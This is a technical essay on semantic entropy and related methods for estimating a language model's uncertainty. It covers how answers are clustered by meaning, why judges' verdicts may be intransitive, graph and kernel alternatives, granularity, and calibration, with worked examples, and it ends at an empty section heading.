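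The gap is harder to identify in questions that begin with "why". Van Fraassen, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that such questions imply a contrast. "Why do birds in the northern hemisphere go south for the winter?" could mean why birds go when mammals and reptiles don't, or why birds go south and not west. One answer might explain why birds can travel so far, and another why the south is warmer. Whether these answers compete depends on which contrast is meant, and the wording of the question doesn't specify it.

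### Questions with several right answers

Some questions have many right answers, and any one of them is enough. Linglib's *Mention-Some Interpretation*, part of the documentation for a library of formal theories in linguistics, gives the example "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" Naming one shop answers the question, even if dozens sell Italian newspapers.

"Name a river in France" works the same way. If a model says "the Seine" five times and "the Loire" five times, mutual entailment puts the answers in two clusters and the entropy is 0.69. The entropy correctly measures how much the answers vary, but it is a misleading sign of error because all ten are right.

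Farquhar and colleagues use different standards for grading answers and clustering them. When a dataset has several reference answers, they ask GPT-4 whether the model's answer means the same as any of them. A model that alternates between two reference answers is therefore graded correct every time but still looks uncertain, which tends to lower the AUROC. BioASQ may be especially prone to this because its questions can have many reference answers.

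Hoche and colleagues make the opposite assumption when they train their judge, that all correct answers to a question mean the same. This is reasonable for questions with one right answer, but for the river question it would teach the judge to group the Seine with the Loire and not with the Thames. That grouping reflects which answers are correct rather than which ones mean the same, and the judge may not know which answers to a new question are correct.

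The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes inquisitive semantics, a theory under which a response counts as an answer if it resolves the question. Both rivers qualify, but the corresponding groups of possible worlds overlap because both rivers can be in France at once. The theory therefore explains why either answer is acceptable, but it doesn't provide the separate groups needed to calculate entropy. For a question like this, a researcher has to decide whether the entropy should measure variety or indicate likely errors, because no single grouping does both.

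### Refusals and hedges

If a model answers "I don't know" ten times, an accurate judge puts all ten responses in one cluster and the entropy is zero. Ten confident answers of "Paris" also have an entropy of zero.

When Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on biographies, it sometimes refused to answer. For each question, they compared the original claim with three new answers. If all three new answers are refusals in one cluster and the claim is in another, the entropy is 0.56, well below the maximum of ln 4 (1.39). They therefore set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half the answers contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear".

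This fix overrides the clusters without changing what counts as the same meaning. It is sensible, because repeated refusals mean the same thing but don't answer the question. But searching for particular words is crude, because "unknown" may be the right answer when the question is who wrote an anonymous poem.

A response that rejects the question's assumption is different from a refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Was there a quorum at the meeting?", to which someone might reply that the meeting never took place. Most theorists don't count this as a direct answer, but it makes a claim that conflicts with both "yes" and "no", so it should have its own cluster.

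Hedged answers are harder to classify. "I think it's Paris" is about what the speaker believes, so it neither entails "It's Paris" nor follows from it. Both mutual entailment and non-defeating entailment separate the two. A judge that looks for the same answer would merge them, but this discards the model's expression of doubt. GPT-4 tended to give long, heavily hedged answers, so Farquhar and colleagues reduced the problem by asking for as few words as possible.

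### Paragraphs with many claims

Mutual entailment becomes almost useless for long answers. Two biographies entail each other only if every claim in each follows from the other, so a single extra fact separates them. If two biographies cover the same 20 points and have an independent 95% chance of agreeing on each one, they will agree on all 20 only 36% of the time. With enough detail, ten biographies will usually form ten clusters, giving an entropy of 2.30 whether they disagree about one minor date or about everything.

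Liu acknowledges that semantic spectral entropy does not account for texts that partly agree. In the hobby experiment, two sentences count as equivalent only if they list exactly the same hobbies. A pair that shares all but one hobby therefore counts as different, just like a pair that shares none.

Looser matching doesn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model rewriting a sentence in a biography may describe the person's family one time and profession the next. Neither version entails the other, so even non-defeating entailment would separate them. The variation shows only that the model could have mentioned several things there, not that it is unsure of any of them.

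This is why the researchers split each biography into claims and asked six short questions about each claim. GPT-4's biographies of 21 people yielded 150 claims, of which 45 were false. GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. The researchers calculated each question's entropy from those three answers and the original claim, then averaged the six entropies to score the claim.

This turns a comparison of whole paragraphs into a test of whether short responses give the same answer, but it makes the result depend on the questions. If a question misses the point of a claim, its answers may vary or agree for reasons unrelated to the claim. Farquhar and colleagues found that the questions sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim, and they identified generating the questions as the main source of errors.

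## When a judge's verdicts do not form clean groups

The entropy formula needs the answers partitioned into groups, but a judge only compares two answers at a time. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and there are about 35 trillion ways to give each pair a yes or a no. Only 115,975 of these patterns describe a partition. The rest violate transitivity, which means that somewhere the judge matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. To get clusters from such verdicts, a researcher needs a procedure that ignores or overrides some of them, and different procedures can give different entropies.

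### The greedy algorithm

Kuhn and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which places the answers one at a time and never revises an earlier decision. The first answer starts the first cluster. The judge compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster. The answer joins a cluster if it matches and starts a new one if it doesn't match any. When all ten answers mean the same, this takes nine comparisons instead of 45, because if B and C both match A, the algorithm puts all three together without comparing B with C.

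Under non-defeating entailment, the looser rule that requires entailment in only one direction and no contradiction, "1989" matches both "9 November 1989" and "10 November 1989", but the two full dates do not match each other. The entropy therefore depends on the order of the answers. If "1989" comes first, both dates match it, so all three answers share a cluster and the entropy is 0. If "9 November 1989" comes first, followed by "1989", those two share a cluster, but "10 November 1989" conflicts with the cluster's first member and starts a new one, so the entropy is 0.64.

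With more answers, the same verdicts can give more than two results. For example, if a model answers "9 November 1989" five times, "1989" four times and "10 November 1989" once, the clusters depend on which answer comes first.

| First answer | Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy | Share of possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1989" | 10 | 0 | 40% |
| "9 November 1989" | 9, 1 | 0.33 | 50% |
| "10 November 1989" | 5, 5 | 0.69 | 10% |

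The order is usually the one in which the researcher sampled the answers. It gives no information about how uncertain the model is, yet here changing it can change the entropy from zero to the maximum for two clusters.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their classifier makes some errors and sometimes matches answers that are not quite equivalent, so its verdicts are not strictly transitive and the clusters might depend on the order of comparison. They judged the problem minor because the equivalences usually looked clear cut in the outputs they inspected, but they give no figures.

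The 2023 inspection concerned strict mutual entailment, under which the order of the answers matters only when the classifier makes a mistake. Under the looser rule, non-defeating entailment, order can matter even with a perfect judge, so the inspection gives little evidence that order is unimportant there.

### How often transitivity fails

A researcher could measure the problem directly by collecting the verdicts on all 45 pairs and counting the sets of three answers in which exactly two of the three pairs match. The closest published figures are for other kinds of judgment.

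*Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) tested whether entailment classifiers can follow a chain of inferences. For example, "Someone knows that a man is jumping off a low wall" entails "A man is jumping off a low wall". If the second sentence leaves open whether a third is true, the classifier should label the first as leaving it open too. On such chains, the classifiers did substantially worse than chance, while people were nearly perfect. People tended to make mistakes on a different type, with verbs such as "hopes" that do not imply that what follows is true. The test covers only one-way entailment, so it doesn't give a failure rate for mutual entailment.

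The available measurements of intransitivity in language models used as judges concern preference. A judge's preferences are intransitive if it prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers to questions, found transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found that such failures are unevenly spread across documents. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle of preferences. On the worst document for the judge Mistral Small, 30.4% of the sets of three summaries formed a cycle.

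These rates may not apply to judging whether two answers mean the same, which is probably easier than judging which of two similar summaries is better. But if inconsistent verdicts about meaning are also concentrated in a few questions, someone who inspects a handful of outputs or relies on a low average rate could easily miss them.

### Repairing the clusters

One way to remove the dependence on order is to link every pair of answers that the judge matches, then treat all answers connected by a chain of links as one cluster. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting errors in models that answer questions about images, does this using either mutual entailment or closeness of embeddings. But a single link can join two large clusters. If the links come from non-defeating entailment, the two contradictory dates always end up in the same cluster because both are linked to "1989". The entailment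 version of *HEDGE* filters out contradictions to prevent opposites from merging.

A stricter repair puts answers in the same cluster only if the judge matches every pair of them. This keeps the two dates apart, but it doesn't determine where "1989" belongs. In the ten-answer example, the entropy is 0.33 if the four bare years join "9 November 1989" and 0.69 if they join "10 November 1989". The researcher needs another rule to choose between these groupings, such as making the largest cluster possible.

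Random mistakes also affect some repairs more than others. Suppose ten differently worded answers all mean the same, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each match. The strict repair keeps all ten together only if all 45 verdicts are right, which happens 10% of the time. The greedy algorithm needs only nine correct verdicts and succeeds 63% of the time. Grouping all answers that are connected through any chain of matches almost never fails, because each answer has many possible links to the rest.

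False matches have the opposite effect. Suppose the ten answers divide evenly between two conflicting meanings, and the judge wrongly matches each conflicting pair with 1% probability. A single false match among the 25 conflicting pairs is enough for the linking method to merge the two meanings, so it merges them 22% of the time. Linking therefore protects against false alarms but is more likely to hide real disagreement.

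Hierarchical clustering allows a compromise. It starts with every answer in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Cutting the resulting tree of merges at a chosen distance gives the final clusters. In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) measure the distance between two clusters as the average distance between their members' embeddings, and cut the tree at a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 0.35. Using the distance between the two closest members instead would give the same result as linking everything connected. Using the distance between the two furthest members would require every pair in a cluster to be within the cut-off, as in the strict repair.

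Suppose "1989" is at distance 0.30 from "9 November 1989" and 0.32 from "10 November 1989", and the two full dates are 0.50 apart. The first merge joins "1989" and "9 November 1989". Their average distance to the remaining date is 0.41. A cut at 0.35 therefore leaves two clusters and an entropy of 0.64, while a cut at 0.45 leaves one cluster and an entropy of 0.

Hoche and colleagues tested how much such a threshold matters by varying the similarity that two answers needed to count as matching, while keeping their embedding judge's similarity scores fixed. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the average AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.656 to 0.751 across 18 combinations of models and datasets. The AUROC was still rising at 0.7, so a higher threshold might have done better. They still used 0.5 for their main results, to avoid choosing a threshold based on the test data.

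A threshold that works well for one embedding model may not suit another, because similarity scores are spread differently in each model. For example, McCabe and colleagues use a distance threshold of 0.075 with a different clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, which groups answers in dense regions.

Karimi and colleagues also soften the clusters after cutting the tree, giving each answer a share in every cluster based on how similar it is to the cluster's centre. In their illustration, nine answers of "Sydney" and one of "Canberra" give cluster weights of 0.87 and 0.13 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. This raises the entropy, as a fraction of its maximum, from 0.47 to about 0.55.

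The formula can change the result far more than it does in this illustration. It converts a cosine similarity of 0 into a score of 0.5, so even an unrelated cluster gets a substantial share of every answer. If the embeddings of "Sydney" and "Canberra" are at right angles, the weights are 0.63 and 0.37, and the entropy is 95% of its maximum. The weights in the illustration would require the two embeddings to point in nearly opposite directions.

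### Methods that give up clusters

Other methods calculate uncertainty directly from the judge's comparisons, without forming clusters. Liang and colleagues classify methods by what they require of the relation between answers:

| Type | What the relation gives | Typical judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | A symmetric and transitive yes or no for each pair | Entailment in both directions |
| Graph | A yes or no, or a score from 0 to 1, that need not be transitive or symmetric | Entailment probabilities |
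| Manifold | A symmetric similarity between points in a shared space | Embeddings |
| Report | No comparison, because the model states its own confidence | The answering model |

Semantic entropy belongs to the cluster type because its formula assumes that matching is transitive, meaning that if answer A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A real entailment classifier may not satisfy this assumption. The graph type doesn't require transitivity, so a judge can match "1989" with two different dates in that year without matching the dates with each other.

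### Kernel Language Entropy

*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) introduced a graph method of the same name. Hoche and colleagues describe its calculation, which has four steps:

1. Build a similarity graph. Each answer is a point, and the judge gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. These similarities form a table, or matrix, W.
2. Calculate the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. D is a matrix with each answer's total similarity to the others on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.
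3. Calculate the heat kernel, K = e^(−tL). If heat starts at one answer and flows along the links for a time t, the kernel gives the amount that reaches each of the others. Heat flows faster between more similar answers.
4. Divide K by the sum of its diagonal entries, then calculate the von Neumann entropy, −Tr(K log K), where Tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. This equals the Shannon entropy of K's eigenvalues, which are the factors by which K stretches or shrinks vectors in certain directions. After the division, they add up to 1, like probabilities.

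The three dates provide a small example. List them as "9 November 1989", "1989" and "10 November 1989", and suppose the judge gives "1989" a similarity of 1 to each full date and gives the two full dates a similarity of 0. The Laplacian is then:

| | 9 November 1989 | 1989 | 10 November 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1989 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1989 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 10 November 1989 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

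The Laplacian's eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. With t = 1, the heat kernel's eigenvalues are e⁰, e⁻¹ and e⁻³, or 1, 0.368 and 0.050. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the entropy of these numbers is 0.71. Listing the answers in a different order rearranges the rows and columns but doesn't change the eigenvalues, so the entropy no longer depends on the order.

It does depend on t. The next table gives the entropy for several sets of three answers at three values of t.

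| Similarities among three answers | t = 0.3 | t = 1 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| "1989" has similarity 1 to each date, dates 0 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| "1989" has similarity 0.5 to each date, dates 0 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| One pair 1, the other two pairs 0 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| All pairs 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

At t = 1, the answers in the third row look more uncertain than those in the fourth. At t = 10, they look far less uncertain, because by then the heat has spread even through the weak links. Changing t can therefore reverse how two questions rank by uncertainty and change the AUROC, even when the judge's similarities stay the same.

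Unanimous answers no longer give a score of zero either. At t = 0.3, the value Hoche and colleagues use, ten answers that all have similarity 1 to each other give an entropy of 1.30, while twenty give 0.32. Scores from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable, even when both samples are unanimous.

Hoche and colleagues call the method a strict generalisation of semantic entropy because it gives the same result when the kernel is block-diagonal, meaning that its entries are zero between clusters. For this to hold, every entry inside a cluster must also be 1/n, where n is the number of answers. A cluster of m answers then contributes one non-zero eigenvalue, m/n, which is its share of the answers. If "9 November 1989" and "1989" form one cluster and "10 November 1989" another, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the entropy is 0.64, the same as the discrete semantic entropy.

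The heat kernel doesn't generally produce these values, even from perfectly separated clusters. As t increases, each cluster ends up with one eigenvalue of the same size, however many answers it contains, so the entropy approaches the logarithm of the number of clusters. For one cluster of nine answers and another of one, it approaches 0.69, although the semantic entropy is 0.33.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the heat kernel helps. Hoche and colleagues used the same DeBERTa classifier for both methods and found an average AUROC of 0.677 for the heat kernel and 0.610 for semantic entropy, while an alternative, the Matérn kernel, reached 0.682. They used the kernel settings that had given the kernel method its best results, which favours it. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found that the heat-kernel version did worse than discrete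 semantic entropy with Llama-3.1-8B on question answering. They also argue that the kernels make the score hard to interpret and may lose information.

### Other graded scores

Nguyen and colleagues propose a simpler formula, motivated by a weakness of clusters with longer answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from SQuAD, the average length of its answers and the number of clusters had a rank correlation of 0.83. As with the biographies, ten answers in ten clusters always score 2.30, however similar they are. The formula uses the similarity f(i, j) between each pair of answers:

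U = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(i, j)/τ)

For each answer i, the inner sum is large if many answers are similar to it. The formula takes the logarithm of this sum, averages over the answers and reverses the sign, so less similarity means more uncertainty. The similarity can come from an entailment classifier, embeddings or a measure of word overlap. If the similarity is τ log(1/n) within a cluster and minus infinity between clusters, the inner sum is the cluster's share of the answers, and the result equals the discrete semantic entropy.

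The setting τ controls how much small differences count. Suppose the similarity of an answer to itself is 1, the maximum. If τ is very small, only answers with a similarity of exactly 1 add anything to each other's sums, and the formula ranks questions much as entropy over distinct strings would. If τ is very large, it ranks them by average similarity. Choosing τ raises the same issue as choosing a clustering threshold, although the score changes gradually.

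On SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's AUROC was 0.07 higher than that of semantic entropy, and its advantage was greatest on questions with many clusters. The formula also had the highest average AUROC across five question-answering datasets with each of two models. Nguyen and colleagues tested one-sentence answers, not paragraphs.

Several other scores use the similarity graph. Degree measures the average similarity between answers. Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian as coordinates for the answers and measures how far the answers lie from their centre. EigV uses the Laplacian's eigenvalues as a graded count of clusters, which works because the Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue for each group of answers with no links to the rest.

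Another spectral score uses the matrix of cosine similarities between the answers' embeddings instead of a Laplacian. The score is the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues after each is divided by the number of answers. It has no kernel setting to choose, and it also equals the discrete semantic entropy when answers have similarity 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters.

Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, base their method on evidence theory. Ordinary probability divides belief among single outcomes, whereas evidence theory can also assign belief to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them. An answer of "1989" could support "9 November or 10 November" without favouring either date. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues use the theory to represent partial ignorance, which comes from the relations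 between the sampled answers, and total ignorance, which comes from answers the sample has missed. They report significantly better uncertainty estimates. The method still needs something to determine how the sampled answers are related.

### Whether graded similarity removes the dependence on the judge

The score from a graded method doesn't depend on the order of the answers, or on a cutoff that turns a similarity of 0.49 into a no and one of 0.51 into a yes. But the similarities still come from a judge, so the judge's mistakes still affect the score.

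Suppose ten answers divide evenly between two contradictory versions. The similarity is 1 within each version and 0.91 between them, which is the average that Hoche and colleagues measured for contradictory answers with the general-purpose embedding model. The entropy of the similarity matrix is then 0.18, although it should be 0.69. This is better than the 0 that a threshold of 0.5 would give, but it still makes an evenly split model look nearly certain.

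The opposite error is just as serious. A model might give the same correct answer ten times, five times in a short version and five times in a long one. The entailment classifier gives such short-long pairs an average similarity of 0.29. If every short-long pair has that similarity and all other pairs have a similarity of 1, the same formula gives 0.65 instead of 0, and the model looks almost as uncertain as one whose answers are evenly split between two meanings.

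Researchers using the same classifier still have to decide how to turn its three labels into a similarity score. Liang and colleagues describe some methods that use the probability of entailment and others that use the probability of contradiction. They also describe Semantic Density, which counts a contradiction as a full unit of distance and a neutral verdict as half. This is a graded version of the choice between mutual entailment and a looser rule. A score that requires entailment in both directions separates "Paris" from "Paris, which lies on the Seine", while one based on contradiction treats them as alike.

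A graded method can involve many settings, as in Li and Du's (2026) *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. They criticise greedy clustering because it is sensitive to the order of the answers, and replace it with overlapping groups, in which each answer can belong partly to several. Their method has a weight η for combining embeddings with entailment scores, a number of groups K, a sharpness τ for the memberships, and a Rényi order α that controls how much the largest eigenvalues count.

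Li and Du got a higher AUROC on all four datasets when they gave each answer partial membership in groups rather than assigning it to a single one. Computing the similarities from an equal mix of embeddings and entailment gave the highest average AUROC, and relying almost entirely on embeddings gave the lowest. They chose α = 2 after comparing six values on the same four datasets they used for their main results, so those results may be somewhat inflated.

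Their formula for the memberships also introduces a new arbitrary choice. It uses the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, and multiplying an eigenvector by −1 gives an equally valid one. The two versions can give an answer different memberships because the formula favours the group with the largest positive entry. Unless the software fixes the signs by some rule, the score can depend on which version it returns, much as the greedy algorithm's score depends on which answer comes first.

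## How fine a difference in meaning should count

A judge can apply its standard correctly and still produce a misleading entropy if the standard is too fine or too coarse for the purpose. On the question about when BSkyB launched its digital service, the judge correctly followed strict mutual entailment when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", but the result was a false alarm. Farquhar and colleagues print three sampled answers, two with the full date and one with only the year. The discrete semantic entropy of these three answers is 0.64 if the year is kept separate and 0 if it is merged with the full date.

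Farquhar and colleagues call the difference "probably irrelevant" in this context, and conclude that clustering requires context and judgement. They also argue that testing against fixed reference answers cannot capture the flexibility of real conversations.

A coarser standard would have fixed this case but caused errors in others. For the question about sotorasib's target, the answers "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" differ only in the last letter, which stands for the amino acid at position 12 of the mutant protein. Sotorasib binds to cysteine (C), so "KRAS G12D" is the wrong target. A judge that checked only for the name KRAS would merge the two answers, and a model that gave each half the time would have a semantic entropy of 0 instead of 0.69.

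Two answers alone can't settle how finely to group them. The standard has to come from something else, such as the question, the user, the reference answer or a numerical threshold. A rule that merges compatible answers and separates conflicting ones works in some cases but fails in others. "5 mg" and "5 mg twice a day" are compatible answers to a question about a drug's dose, yet a patient who acts on the first may take half the intended amount. "1 October 1998" and "2 October 1998" conflict, but the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants the year.

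### The wording of the question

Some questions specify how detailed the answer should be. "In what year did the service start?" calls for a year, and "On what date?" calls for a day. Relying on the wording is practical because the judge always has the question and needs no information about who is asking, and anyone can check its decision afterwards.

Many questions don't specify how detailed the answer should be. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Where was the skateboarder Tony Hawk born?", which can be answered truthfully with "San Diego", "California" or "the United States". Even when a question does specify the detail, the asker may need less. Someone who asks for the date of a launch may only be checking that it happened before 2000.

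### The user's decision

Semantic entropy is meant to help a user decide whether to rely on an answer. This suggests counting two answers as the same if the user would do the same thing after reading either one. If every answer leads to exactly one action, this rule is an equivalence relation, so each answer falls into exactly one cluster. The rule also explains the cases above, since a doctor choosing a drug would act differently on G12C and G12D, while someone filling in a timeline marked only in years would write 1998 after reading either answer.

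Dixon (2026) similarly argues in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* that uncertainty should be about the states that matter for a decision, such as competing diagnoses. In Dixon's example, a model assessing a patient gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Both phrases express the same assessment, so the urgent state has a total probability of 0.60. If rewording the prompt changes the two probabilities to 0.20 and 0.40, the most likely phrase changes, but the urgent state still has 0.60.

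A system rarely knows what the user will do with an answer. Two people can ask the same question for different reasons, and one person's needs can change. A user who was content with "1998" might next ask whether BSkyB's service started before a rival's that launched in November of that year, which depends on the month. *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) formalizes this point by giving a condition under which the probabilities of the grouped meanings are enough to work out a later step. If the condition fails, the grouping has lost distinctions that the later step needs.

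A system could avoid guessing how much detail a user needs by reporting the entropy at two levels. For the ten answers about the Berlin Wall, it would report 0.33 for the year and a further 0.95 for differences among answers that give the same year. A user who needs only the year can ignore the second number. This works when one grouping subdivides the other, as days subdivide years, but the groupings that matter for many decisions don't nest this way.

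### The reference answer

Researchers usually test semantic entropy by checking whether it predicts which answers a grader will mark wrong. For that purpose, it makes sense to group answers as finely as the grader does. If the grader accepts any answer with the right year, differences in the day can't make an answer wrong, and counting them as uncertainty only adds noise.

Clustering and grading often follow different standards. Farquhar and colleagues clustered answers using GPT-3.5 and an entailment test, but graded them using GPT-4 and a looser question about whether the meaning was the same. The two methods may well give different results for an answer that gives only a year.

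A reference answer is also a questionable guide to how much detail matters, because whoever wrote it may have had no particular reason to choose "1998" over "1 October 1998". And a user's new question has no reference answer, which is why the system needs an uncertainty score.

One partial remedy is to write references at several levels of detail. Ellinger and colleagues describe GRANOLA-EQ, a dataset by Yona, Aharoni and Geva that lists increasingly coarse answers to each question, about three on average. Such a list is fairer to a model that correctly answers "California". But it only shows that "San Diego" and "California" are both acceptable. A judge still has to decide whether they belong in one cluster. The choice of levels also isn't neutral, because Yona, Aharoni and Geva used a language model to write the lists and set the number of levels for each question.

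### A threshold

A researcher who uses embeddings can set the granularity with a number, as Karimi and colleagues do with their distance threshold. The number is at least explicit, so other researchers can reproduce it or adjust it on one set of questions before testing it on another.

But one threshold has to serve every question, and the distance between embeddings doesn't measure how much a difference matters. To get both earlier cases right, the threshold would have to merge "1998" with "1 October 1998" and separate "G12C" from "G12D". That is possible only if the embedding model happens to place the dates closer together than the proteins, even though the proteins' names differ by a single character.

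Karimi and colleagues use a second threshold for grading, labeling an answer correct if its embedding is similar enough to that of the reference answer. They set this threshold separately from the clustering threshold, so two answers can share a cluster even though only one counts as correct.

### How finely models answer

Ellinger and colleagues developed Granuscore to measure how fine-grained a text is without a reference answer. It uses a language model that places concepts in a curved space, with general ones near the centre and specific ones further out. Decision trees compute a score from a phrase's distance from the centre and its similarity to 999 fixed concepts. Granuscore then converts this score to a percentile among about 119,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. For longer texts, it averages over the phrases that refer to things.

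Lower scores mean finer detail. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing "San Diego" with "California" raises the score to 40, and replacing it with "the United States" raises it to 55. When Ellinger and colleagues tested the measure on pairs of answers to the same GRANOLA-EQ question, it identified the coarser answer 89% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini was right 82% of the time, and counting words was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

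When they replaced the special embeddings with ones from MiniLM, a widely used general-purpose family, accuracy fell to about 70%. Karimi and colleagues cluster answers with a MiniLM encoder, so this result is a reason to doubt that their threshold controls granularity consistently. The evidence is indirect, because deciding which of two answers is coarser is a different task from deciding whether they mean the same.

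Ellinger and colleagues then scored the questions, reference answers and model answers for four datasets with 16,689 questions in total. They ran five models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and had GPT-4.1 nano grade the answers. The table gives the average scores.

| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.1 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Reference answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
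| Model's answer | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |

The models' answers were coarser than the references on average, by 10 points when correct and 20 when wrong. The gap was larger for wrong answers because the references were much finer on those questions. The wrong answers themselves were slightly finer than the correct ones. Ellinger and colleagues suggest that models often keep to the level of detail implied by the question and don't adapt it to how confident they are.

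The gap alone only weakly predicts whether a model will fail to answer correctly (AUROC 0.62). Part of the gap may also come from the form of the texts, since a full-sentence answer can repeat general words from the question that a short reference leaves out. The models were less accurate on datasets with finer references, but there may be other reasons for that. For example, they averaged 8% on SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen because earlier GPT models found them hard.

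Still, the scores show that references and answers can differ in their level of detail, so a judge has to allow for this. An answer's level also depends on the question. "England" appears 487 times in GRANOLA-EQ, at different places in the lists for different questions.

An answer's level of detail might also indicate uncertainty. Ellinger and colleagues note that people who are unsure of the details often give a coarser answer that they are confident in. If a language model did this, a bare "1998" could indicate uncertainty about the day, and merging it with the full date would discard that information. But according to their summary of the GRANOLA-EQ results, models with standard sampling tend to give too much detail and often get it wrong. A bare year is therefore poor evidence that a model omitted the day because it was uncertain.

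### Confidence depends on the grouping too

Granularity also affects the model's confidence, a simpler measure than entropy, which is the share of the answers in the largest cluster. Grouping the ten Berlin answers by exact content gives clusters of four, three, two and one, so the confidence is 0.4. It rises to 0.9 when the answers are grouped by year, because nine of them then fall in one cluster.

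Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of the questions answered with a confidence of 0.4, the model should get 40% right. Suppose a researcher takes the most common answer to each of 100 questions whose answers split like the Berlin ones. That answer matches the reference in every detail on 40 questions and has the right year on 90.

| | Grader requires every detail (40 right) | Grader requires only the year (90 right) |
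|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.4, from exact clusters | Calibrated | Underconfident by 0.5 |
| Confidence of 0.9, from year clusters | Overconfident by 0.5 | Calibrated |

The model and its answers are the same in all four cells. Clustering by exact content and grading by year would make the model look badly underconfident, and doing the reverse would make it look badly overconfident, but neither result would be evidence of a fault in the model.

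Matching the two standards removes this artefact but doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose the most common answer again matches the reference exactly on 40 questions, but gives a different year on the other 60. The exact confidence of 0.4 is still calibrated, while the year confidence of 0.9 is now too high because the answer has the right year on only 40 questions.

### Calibration relative to a grouping

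*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) builds this dependence into its definition. A collapsing function, B, takes a question x and an answer z and returns a class. B can group answers by meaning, but the theory allows any function. The probability of a class k, written π(k), is the total probability of the answers that B puts in it, as with a cluster in semantic entropy.

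The model's prediction is the most probable class, k*, and its confidence is π(k*). If y is the reference answer, the model is "B-confidence-calibrated" when, among questions with any given confidence,

average of [1 if B(x, y) = k*, otherwise 0] = π(k*)

The same function, B, groups both the model's answers and the reference answer by meaning, so clustering can't be finer or coarser than grading. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model may be calibrated for some choices of B but not for others.

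With very fine groupings, confidence can be calibrated under this definition without reflecting any doubt about the facts. Suppose a model always answers correctly when asked when the Berlin Wall fell, but gives the full date 40% of the time and otherwise only the month or the year. Its exact confidence is 0.4. If the references for such questions vary in detail in the same proportions, that confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it measures only how predictable the level of detail is.

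At the other extreme, a function that puts every answer in one class gives a confidence of 1, and the prediction is always right because the reference is in that class too. The model is perfectly calibrated but the score is useless, so a researcher can't conclude from good calibration that they have chosen the right granularity.

### Why a model might be calibrated about meanings

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. This training does not explicitly target meanings, so it is surprising that the model's confidence over meanings is calibrated at all. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a three-step explanation.

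The first step, which Nakkiran and colleagues prove, connects calibration to the training loss. The loss is the average of −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the correct text y for question x. Suppose that on questions where a model's confidence is 0.7, it is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every answer in its top class by about 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, lowers the confidence to 0.6. Answers within each class keep the same relative probabilities. This simple adjustment lowers the average loss on these questions by 0.02 nats. The proof shows that a model is perfectly calibrated for B exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. This holds for every B, fine or coarse.

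The second step is the assumption that training finds improvements that are easy for the model to learn. The third is about when this improvement is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make answers meaning "Paris" less likely, it must adjust its first token before it has settled on a wording. Nakkiran and colleagues show that this adjustment takes little extra computation if the model can already estimate, at each point in an answer, how likely the answer is to end up in the model's top class. They partially prove weaker versions of these two steps and describe the whole chain as a conjecture.

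They predict that a base model will be calibrated for a given B if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be spread over B's classes. Learning this doesn't require identifying the correct class. Granularity could matter here because some groupings should be easier to predict than others. A model might readily predict that it will answer "1989" but not how much detail it will add.

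### The experiments and where calibration fails

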